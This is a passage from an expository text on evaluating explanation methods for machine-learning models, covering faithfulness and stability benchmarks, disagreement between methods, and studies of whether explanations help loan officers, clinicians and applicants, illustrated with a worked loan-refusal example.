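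To compare F-Fidelity with other tests, the researchers took explanations from established methods and replaced more and more of each with noise. Explanations with less noise should be better, so the researchers knew the right order in advance. One experiment used small photographs and Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions to which a late layer of an image network responds. Each test's ranking was scored from 1 for the right order to −1 for its exact reverse. When the important parts were removed, the plain test scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60.

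ROAR therefore ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, but this was an extreme case. On a second set of photographs, the plain test scored 0.97, F-Fidelity scored 1 and ROAR scored −0.63. When the researchers kept the important parts and removed the others, all the tests recovered the right order on both sets. On short texts classified by sentiment, the plain test already worked well.

Zheng and colleagues also show that testers can use F-Fidelity to estimate how many features an explanation should name. Under idealised assumptions, the result improves as the tester enlarges the set of important features until it contains every feature in the most influential group, and eventually gets worse after that.

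F-Fidelity's main weakness is that it still tests an altered copy of the model. A lender using it to defend a loan refusal would have to show that the copy behaves like the original on ordinary applicants.

### Data with known answers

Testers can avoid removing features by creating a task whose answer they know. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* generates tables with 10,000 cases and 48 features. Each case gets its label from one of several rules, which use one to ten features, and the dataset records which rule and features produced the label.

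Moustafa generated 4,082 such datasets with different combinations of rules, trained a model on each, and selected 11 that ranged from the easiest to the hardest. A tester can then count how many of the true features an explanation includes and how many false ones, and check whether the features are in the right order.

The known answer describes how the labels were generated, which may differ from how the model predicts them. If one feature determines the label and another is strongly correlated with it, the model may use the second. A faithful explanation would then score lower for identifying the second feature. Checking that the model predicts almost perfectly reduces this risk but does not remove it.

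The risk is greater when the "known answer" comes from people who marked the parts of a text or image they considered important. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that such tests tend to measure plausibility. Tests against data with known or annotated answers are still popular and form the largest of the 41 groups, with 119 references.

It is safer to get known answers from a model whose workings are fully known, such as the loan model here. Only 12 references in the review use this approach. It is limited because a method can succeed on a small formula and fail on a network with millions of parameters.

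### Randomising the model

Sanity checks set a much lower standard. The tester replaces the trained model's parameters with random numbers and computes the explanation again. A model with random parameters has learned nothing, so its explanation should look very different. In a second version, the tester trains a new model on the same data with shuffled labels, so the model has no real pattern to learn.

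Adebayo and colleagues published these checks in 2018. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, recounts that several widely used methods produced similar-looking image maps even after the randomisation. Such a map may mostly show the edges and shapes in the picture, and so look convincing whatever the model does.

The false letter about the applicant's income would fail this check because it would be the same for any model. Shapley values for the loan model would pass because they change whenever the 4, 3 or 2.5 changes. But passing proves little, since a method that reported every contribution with the wrong sign would also change with the model.

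### What large comparisons have found

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark built to find out how much the choice of metric matters. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It examines 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset, using photographs, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape).

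The metrics often conflicted. For four of the methods on photographs, metrics for the same quality agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, was the best method overall. On photographs, it ranked first of 17 on insertion but 11th on infidelity, so a researcher who reported only one of these metrics could present it as excellent or mediocre.

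The type of data also mattered. LIME's average rank for faithfulness was close to 15 out of 17 on photographs, but about 5 out of 14 on point clouds, where it had the best average of any method. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the lower dimension of point clouds. On photographs, LIME also depends on how the analyst divides the image into regions.

Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over from one model architecture to another, though Grad-CAM and its relatives were among the exceptions. In 2026, Kowsar and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion after testing 11 methods on three vision models: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP (which learned from pairs of images and texts). They used ordinary photographs and ten sets of medical images.

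The best method overall depended on the model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was best on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM was best on ViT-Base, and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, was best on CLIP. ViT-Base and CLIP have the same architecture, so the way a model was trained seems to matter too.

The benchmark included a method that follows random paths, as a baseline that other methods should beat. On CT images with ResNet-50, this baseline had an average rank of 6.50, better than occlusion at 6.67 and Grad-CAM at 7.78 (lower is better). These ranks combine six metrics, only three of which the researchers classify as measures of faithfulness, and most of the methods were close together. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose Grad-CAM for a medical model just because it did well on photographs.

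The two benchmarks agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Grad-CAM's rank depends on the model, and LATEC did not include any model trained like CLIP. Anyone choosing an explanation method for an image model should test it on that model.

The 32 tabular datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) are closer to credit data. The paper compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average, on logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models.

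One metric measured how well the contributions matched the changes in the prediction when the tester altered features. The researchers grouped the results by the models' accuracy. On cases that all the models got right, the group averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation did so well because the method and the metric use similar logic. The one-at-a-time effects had the same advantage in the loan example.

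The three methods scored almost equally on selectivity, a version of the deletion curve, with averages of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 in one typical group. Using only 200 samples per explanation may also have worsened KernelSHAP's results, since the datasets had 93 features on average. The study did not include TreeSHAP, which needs no such sampling, so it gives a lender little reason to switch from TreeSHAP to feature ablation.

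### Testing an explanation in practice

Few metrics have a threshold for a good result, according to Dembinsky and colleagues, who suggest using several metrics and comparing the explanation with a random one. Together with the analysis by Shanklin and colleagues, this leads to a workable procedure:

1. State the claim in words that could turn out to be false. "D and Q were the main reasons" is too vague. "Without D and Q, her probability of default would have been much lower" is definite enough.
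2. Pick the test that matches the claim. This one needs comprehensiveness. A claim that D and Q were almost enough on their own needs sufficiency, and a claim that D added 3 to the log-odds needs a correspondence test. Removed features should take the values of the reference profile that the explanation uses.
3. Run the same test on random explanations of the same length.
4. Report the spread over many people, and over any random choices in the test, as well as the average.

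For the loan applicant, a randomly chosen pair of her four features has an average comprehensiveness of 0.86. D and Q, the features with the two largest Shapley values for her log-odds, score 0.85, so on this test they do about as well as a random pair. On sufficiency, where lower is better, D and Q score 0.59, far better than the random-pair average of 0.86.

The spread matters because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the lender names the two largest contributions to the log-odds in every refusal. Comprehensiveness is then 0.85 for people with all four problems, even though their explanation does no better than chance. It is 0.73 for people with H, U and D, and 0.62 for people with H, U and Q. These lower scores are the highest possible for those two groups, whose probabilities of default were only 0.73 and 0.62 to begin with.

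## Checking that explanations are stable and that methods agree

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and still be only one of several that the lender could have sent. The reasons may change if the lender reruns the software, retrains the model or switches to another explanation method, or if a small detail of the application changes. Each of these possibilities needs its own check, with everything else held fixed.

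| What changes | What stays fixed | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random seed | Model, applicant and settings | Jaccard distance between the top features of two runs |
| The input, slightly | Model, method and decision | Rank correlation between the two explanations |
| The model, through retraining | Method, applicant and decision | Overlap of the top features |
| The method | Model and applicant | Agreement on the top features, their order and their signs |

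For two lists of the k most important features:

overlap = (features on both lists) / k

Jaccard distance = 1 − (features on both lists) / (features on at least one list)

Identical lists have an overlap of 1 and a Jaccard distance of 0.

### A new random seed

The refused loan applicant has a short credit history (H), high use of her limit (U), missed payments (D) and many recent inquiries (Q). The exact Shapley values of her log-odds never change between runs, but estimates from sampled feature orders do. If the lender samples ten random orders, H and U may get unequal shares of their joint effect, and the one with the larger share can rank above Q or even D. D and Q correctly rank as the top two in only 66% of runs, and two runs give different top pairs 51% of the time. With 100 orders, the top pairs differ only about 2% of the time.

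Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found similar changes on real credit data. They ran KernelSHAP five times for each person on the same trained model, drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases each time. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Yet the Euclidean distance between the two sets of contributions almost never exceeded the researchers' threshold. Several contributions were probably close in size, so a small shift could reorder them. A lender that has to name principal reasons should therefore measure changes in the ranking of features as well as in their contributions.

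TreeSHAP with a fixed set of reference cases avoids this problem.

### A slightly different input

One older measure, local Lipschitz continuity, is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the size of the input change, that any small input change can cause. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, object that such measures also count cases in which the model's prediction changes. In those cases the explanation should change, because it explains a different prediction. Their benchmark, FASS, compares two explanations only if the model's top prediction stays the same.

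FASS alters photographs in five ways: rotating them by 15 degrees, shifting them by 20 pixels, making them brighter, adding noise and compressing them. It then averages three scores: the visual similarity of the two maps, the rank correlation of all their values, and the Jaccard overlap (1 minus the Jaccard distance) of the top 100 values. The researchers tested four methods and four networks on about 70,000 images. These are the averages for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

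| Method | Visual similarity | Rank score | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and dataset. Its maps start as coarse grids of 7 by 7 cells, which smooths out small changes. The other methods did worse than they appear to in the table, because the benchmark rescales the rank correlation so that unrelated rankings score 0.5. Integrated gradients' score of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2.

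Only 34.5% of photographs kept their prediction with noise and 30.9% with rotation, and 1% or fewer did with each of the other three changes. The reported average of 63.3% for ImageNet is higher than the ranges for the five changes allow, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise, but acknowledge that this is mostly a comparison of rotation with noise. FASS also compares maps pixel by pixel, so a map that correctly follows a rotated object loses points.

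An explanation can rightly change even when the decision stays the same. Suppose the loan model counts five or more inquiries as "many", and the applicant's number drops from five to four. Her log-odds fall from 3.5 to 1, so the lender still refuses her, but Q disappears from the explanation. A stricter filter would require the score to stay almost the same, as well as the decision to stay fixed.

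### A retrained model

For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained 100 neural networks in each of many settings. In some settings they varied only the starting weights, in others only the order of the training data, and in others only the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They compared explanations between networks that were almost equally accurate and predicted the same class.

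On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the lowest overlap between top features. Average accuracy did not reflect this. On a dataset of spoken letters, it was about 86% regardless of which source of randomness the researchers varied.

Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they reran SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on datasets of about 45,000. A large lender may therefore gain more from using a bigger reference sample, and a small lender may gain more from making its model more stable.

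Both studies varied only the random elements of training. A lender that wants to know how its reasons for decisions might change next year should also retrain on random resamples of its past loans. It can use the same retrained models to check whether its advice to applicants would still work.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so the researchers based six measures of agreement on those concerns.

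The last column gives the measures for the loan applicant, with k = 2. They compare the Shapley values of her log-odds, where D and Q rank highest, with those of the decision, where H and U rank highest.

| Measure | What it records | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features on both lists | 0 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0 |
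| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share on both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of chosen features | −0.94 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | Four of six pairs reversed |

Both explanations are correct, but they disagree almost completely. Sign agreement is 0 even though every contribution is positive, because it counts only features that appear on both lists.

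Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. On a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001.

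Feature agreement should be compared with what chance would produce. The defendants' data had seven features, and the researchers looked at the top five. Two random lists of five out of seven share 71% of their features on average, so even a fairly high score could mean little.

In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent the method was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations disagree at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements and two proposed using a metric such as fidelity.

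### Error, a different question or a different model

Methods can disagree because of an error, usually because one of them took too few samples. The lender can check this by rerunning both methods with new seeds and many more samples. If the gap closes, the disagreement was an error. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement they found. It explains none of the conflict between {D, Q} and {H, U}, since both sets of values are exact.

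Two methods can also conflict because they measure different things, so Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. The lender can test for this by matching the output, the reference and the rule for absent features across the methods, one at a time, and checking after each change whether the conflict disappears. In the loan example, it disappears once both calculations explain the log-odds.

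If no choice of settings makes two methods match, interactions between features may be the reason. *GRANITE* (2026) describes how to find regions of the data in which explanations agree. In the loan model, people with high use of their limit form such a region. With U fixed, the formula is a plain sum, so removing one problem at a time and computing Shapley values both give 4 for H, 3 for D and 2.5 for Q.

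The third possibility is a real difference between equally accurate models. The scorecard from the section on rules makes the same decisions as the loan model. But the Shapley values of its points put H and U first, while those of the loan model's log-odds put D and Q first. To detect this kind of difference, the lender should keep the method and its settings fixed and change only the model. (If it explains the decision instead of the score, the two models get identical values.)

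*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common such differences are. The study trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared SHAP explanations for cases in which all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. In 76.8%, at least one of the top three features differed. Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. Some of this gap may come from error or from SHAP methods that measure different quantities, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and sampled KernelSHAP values for the regression.

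Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations over all pairs of models and treating an explanation as unreliable if the average is below 0.5. A low average is a useful warning that the reasons depend heavily on the choice of model. But a refusal letter can still be accurate when the average is low, because it has to describe the model the lender used.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

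The false letter about low income would be perfectly stable if the lender sent it to every refused applicant, because it would stay the same with a new seed, a slightly different input or a retrained model. Stability is therefore worth measuring only for explanations that have passed a faithfulness test. The lender should also check that explanations differ when they should, for example between someone refused with H, U and D and someone refused with H, U and Q.

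The same thing can happen with real methods. Hwang and colleagues tested a popular shortcut that replaces the reference population with a few typical profiles. It made SHAP much more stable, but on the dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top three features in 78% to 90% of its explanations differed from the full-population result by more than the researchers' threshold. Grad-CAM, the most stable method in FASS, had a worse average rank than random paths in one of the medical comparisons described earlier.

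Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are correct, because two methods can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a model so that different methods agree more about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes.

### When the provider benefits from the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refused loan. The lender produces the explanation and benefits if nobody can challenge it. It can choose the method, the settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model. On one diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations for the same person could differ. On a German credit dataset,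 a lender could choose from more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant.

In the loan example, the lender needs only one of these choices. The table shows the Shapley values for the applicant's log-odds when the lender compares her with different people the model would approve.

| Problems of the reference applicant | H | U | D | Q | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D and Q |
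| U | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | H and D |
| H | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | U and D |
| U and D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | H and Q |
| H and D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | U and Q |
| D and Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | H and U |

The lender can obtain any of the six possible pairs, and every number is correct.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a black box is uniquely correct. This is true until someone fixes the output, the reference and the treatment of absent features, after which the Shapley values are unique. An outside examiner therefore needs to fix everything on the earlier checklist for reporting contributions, from the model version to the random seed, before she sees any explanation. She should also decide in advance how many reasons to report.

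The examiner also needs to be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance for discrimination. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but the applicant still needs accurate reasons. Explanations can also save the examiner work. Yadav (2022), in *XAudit*, found counterfactuals extremely helpful for auditing.

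If the examiner also has the source code and training data, she can check whether the lender implemented the method properly and retrain the model with other settings. She would still struggle to prove that the lender should have chosen a different, equally accurate model. Access to the code also matters because providers can build systems to produce misleading results on common checks of explanations.

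An examiner who sees only past decisions and their explanations will find it much harder to check those explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) analyses how many cases she would need, which depends on how local the explanations are. If an explanation covers only applicants very similar to a given one, she can test it only on such applicants, and a sample of past decisions may contain none.

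## Testing whether explanations help people

A lender can show that an explanation is faithful and stable without knowing whether it helps the loan officer or applicant who reads it. Finding out requires an experiment with people, and the result depends heavily on what the experiment measures.

### What to measure

In a simulation test, people read explanations and then predict what the model will do in other cases. The cases must be new because an explanation of the original case reveals the decision. Suppose a loan officer has read that the model refused the applicant mainly because of missed payments (D) and recent inquiries (Q). A tester then asks what the model would decide about someone with only those two problems. The officer will probably predict a refusal, although the model would grant the loan. An officer who has read the exact rule should predict correctly.

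Someone who can predict the model perfectly may still make a bad decision by following it. Many studies therefore measure how often the person and the AI together reach the right answer. The fair comparison is between people who see the AI's advice with an explanation and people who see only the advice. If the comparison group gets no AI, the study can't separate the benefits of the explanation from those of the advice.

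Accuracy can also hide what people do with wrong advice. *Over-reliance* is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's decision matches the AI's, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it. *Under-reliance* is the share of cases with right advice in which the person decides differently. In this invented example, an officer reviews 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them:

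| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 10% | 60% | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 5% | 80% | 80 |

The explanations made the officer follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that they had no effect. If the model's accuracy later fell to 50%, 65% of her decisions would be correct without explanations and 57.5% with them.

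An officer who agrees with the model's mistake might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the model's influence, some experiments therefore ask people for an estimate before and after they see the model's. The *weight of advice* is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between her first estimate and the model's. If she first puts the risk of default at 20%, the model says 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.75.

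The refused applicant cares instead about whether she can get the decision changed. A tester could plant an error in each participant's file, send an explanation to half of them, and count how many in each half find the error and how many then get the loan. The two counts can differ. If the credit agency wrongly recorded missed payments, a letter that names D and Q helps the applicant notice, but the lender would still refuse her after correcting the record. If the wrong entry is high use of her credit limit (U), correcting it would get her the loan, but the letter doesn't mention it. Such experiments seem to be very rare, and most studies test people who receive an AI's advice rather than the people it affects.

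### Readable models and unnoticed errors

In the best-known experiments on readable models, people estimated apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; published at a conference in 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The first had 1,250 participants, recruited online in the US. Two groups saw predictions from a model with two features, and two saw predictions from a model with eight. In each pair, one group also saw the model's whole formula. A fifth group had no model.

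The models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time. Then, for each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, as the researchers expected. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely, because its predictions were better than their own.

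The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003), even though seeing the $350,000 figure should have made the problem easier to spot. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

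The researchers suspected that the formulas overloaded people with information. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw one in the first two experiments.

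These results are some evidence against the argument that people can catch a readable model's mistakes because they can follow its calculation. However, the participants were not professionals, and each saw only two unusual apartments. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day might well learn where it goes wrong.

### Doctors with a biased AI

Professionals did not do much better in a medical trial. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

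Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps marking the areas of the X-ray the model had used.

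| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps of the biased models showed signs of the bias. One highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Such an odd explanation puts people on their guard only if they know how to read it.

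The explanations recovered 2.3 of the lost points, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps might therefore help somewhat against biased advice, but the trial shows they are far from a reliable safeguard, because clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than with no AI.

### Results from many studies

The most useful recent summary of how explanations affect accuracy is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, in which Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies where people chose between two answers. This meta-analysis reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among people.

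People did clearly better with explained AI advice than with no support (g = 0.52). The gain over AI advice alone was only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), based on about 7,700 participants. If loan officers' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one percentage point.

Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature importance, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases. The analysis combines cases with right and wrong advice, so opposite effects like those in the loan officer's table could cancel out.

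Individual studies of experts and of newer explanation formats had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important pixels, but the 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not significant. In *From Text to Trust*, people used an AI's help to predict incomes and reoffending, and adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

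Later work therefore mostly supports the apartment experiments' finding that explanations do not reliably help people catch errors. It is less clear that explanations make people worse at this, since in Jabbour's trial, if explanations made any difference, they helped people catch errors.

### Trust, satisfaction and confidence

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing whether it helped them, and the answers tend to be favorable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before, which a questionnaire cannot show. People would probably also give high ratings to the false letter about the applicant's low income.

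People's ratings can rise along with their over-reliance on the AI. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people explored explanations through an interface, in some cases by chatting with an assistant. They reported better understanding and more trust, which partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. People who trusted the AI more ignored good advice less often, but following bad advice cancelled the benefit. People's actual understanding of the features, rather than how useful they found the explanations, seemed to help them rely on the AI appropriately.

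In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices, explanations directly reduced harmful uses of the AI's advice. They also increased such uses indirectly, by making people see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome. The estimates of these two effects are less certain than a plain comparison of groups, because the researchers randomised only the explanations and not how much people trusted the AI.

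People's stated confidence does not always match their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported more confidence in the model than people with the complex black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not follow the model any more closely. The difference in confidence almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

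*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether automated metrics can replace studies with people. It compared eight versions of Shapley values and a control condition without explanations. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases of possible fraud, credit risk and similar problems. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest contributions and a few automatically written reasons, then decided whether the case was a risk.

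No version reliably improved accuracy. Three versions raised confidence the most, including the one based on the conditional rule. With that version, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% higher than without an explanation. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is too strong, because one version left it practically unchanged. Higher confidence without better decisions is a bad sign, because a confident analyst has less reason to check.

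The researchers then tested whether metrics of faithfulness and sparsity (how far an explanation concentrates on a few features) predicted how clear people found an explanation and how confident they felt. No metric was positively associated with either, and people were less confident with sparser explanations. The researchers call this a decoupling of metrics from "human utility", but they measured clarity and confidence with ratings, which have their usual weaknesses. The finding is a good reason not to present a faithfulness score as evidence that people will understand an explanation, but it doesn't show that faithful explanations are no better for decisions than unfaithful ones.

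### When explanations improved decisions

Some trials have found gains in accuracy, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. However, the strep throat study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised accuracy. Greater agreement can still be valuable if an AI is very accurate and clinicians are too reluctant to use it, but the study can't show what would happen when the AI is wrong.

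Explanations may also work better when people can learn from them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They measured whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone, a much harder test than Haag's. Only ten of the studies had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

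With explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it tended to do better, but the interval around the estimate of 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Feedback can't be enough on its own, because participants in the first apartment experiment practised with the true prices and still missed the errors.

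The idea is plausible but hard to apply to lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. A lender could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans with known outcomes.

Simpler additions can also help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's level of confidence significantly changed how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, while explanations in words or pictures did not. The note about unusual apartments worked in a similar way, by telling people when to be careful, which they would have to work out for themselves from a list of reasons. For the loan officer, a warning that the model was trained on few applicants like this one may be more useful than another bar chart.

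### Legal experts judge a refused loan

The closest thing to a test of whether explanations help refused applicants is a study of expert opinion. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked specialists in EU data protection law to judge explanations of a refused loan against the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

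The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. They saw explanations for two customers whom a random forest had refused, one correctly classed as high-risk and one wrongly. All nine saw a global chart of SHAP values for the model. Each also saw two of these three local explanations:

- SHAP charts for the individual customer
- a table from DiCE with two altered versions of the customer that the model would have accepted
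- a pair of rules from LORE, a method that states one rule behind the decision and another that would have led to the opposite one

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee had trouble with them despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. The global chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Experts also wanted information about the data behind the model and how much each feature affected the result. For the LORE rules, they wanted to know what would happen if the customer changed something other than what the rule suggested.

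The experts liked the DiCE table best, and a small majority thought it would help a customer contest the decision. But they considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought it would please a customer who wanted to reapply, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

Some experts also found that the explanations lacked a justification, meaning the bank's reasons for considering these features a proper basis for refusing credit. A method that only describes the model cannot supply these reasons, so the lender has to write them. The experts preferred plain text combined with charts, and one suggested giving a short explanation first, with more detail for those who want it.

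Nine people are too few to rank the methods, especially since only four saw the LORE rules. The study is also based on lawyers' opinions of what customers could do with an explanation, not on tests with customers. It is most useful for its list of missing information, which a lender can compare with its own letters.

### A minimal protocol

A lender that wants to know whether its explanations help can start with a fairly simple experiment:

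1. Choose one main outcome before collecting any data. For loan officers, this could be over-reliance. For applicants, it could be the share who find a planted error or correctly name a change that would get them the loan.
2. Recruit the people who will use the explanations. Results from data scientists reveal little about applicants.
3. Randomly assign officers to three conditions: no AI, advice without an explanation, and advice with one. Applicants need at least a letter with an explanation and one that only announces the refusal.
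4. Include enough cases in which the model is wrong. The lender can find some by running its current model on old loans with known outcomes, and picking people it would refuse who in fact repaid and people it would accept who defaulted.
5. Copy the conditions of real work, including time pressure and feedback. Officers should write down their own judgement before seeing the advice only if they will also do so at work, because this step may itself help them notice errors.
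6. Test understanding with new cases, such as a person who has only the two problems named in the letter.
7. Report results for right and wrong advice separately, with confidence intervals. Ratings of trust and clarity can go in as extra information.

If the test contains more wrong advice than officers meet at work, the lender has to reweight the results to estimate everyday accuracy. In the loan officer's table, the model is wrong 20% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time and officers behaved the same way, they would decide correctly 87.5% of the time without explanations and 91.25% with them, so the explanations would raise accuracy despite the increase in over-reliance.

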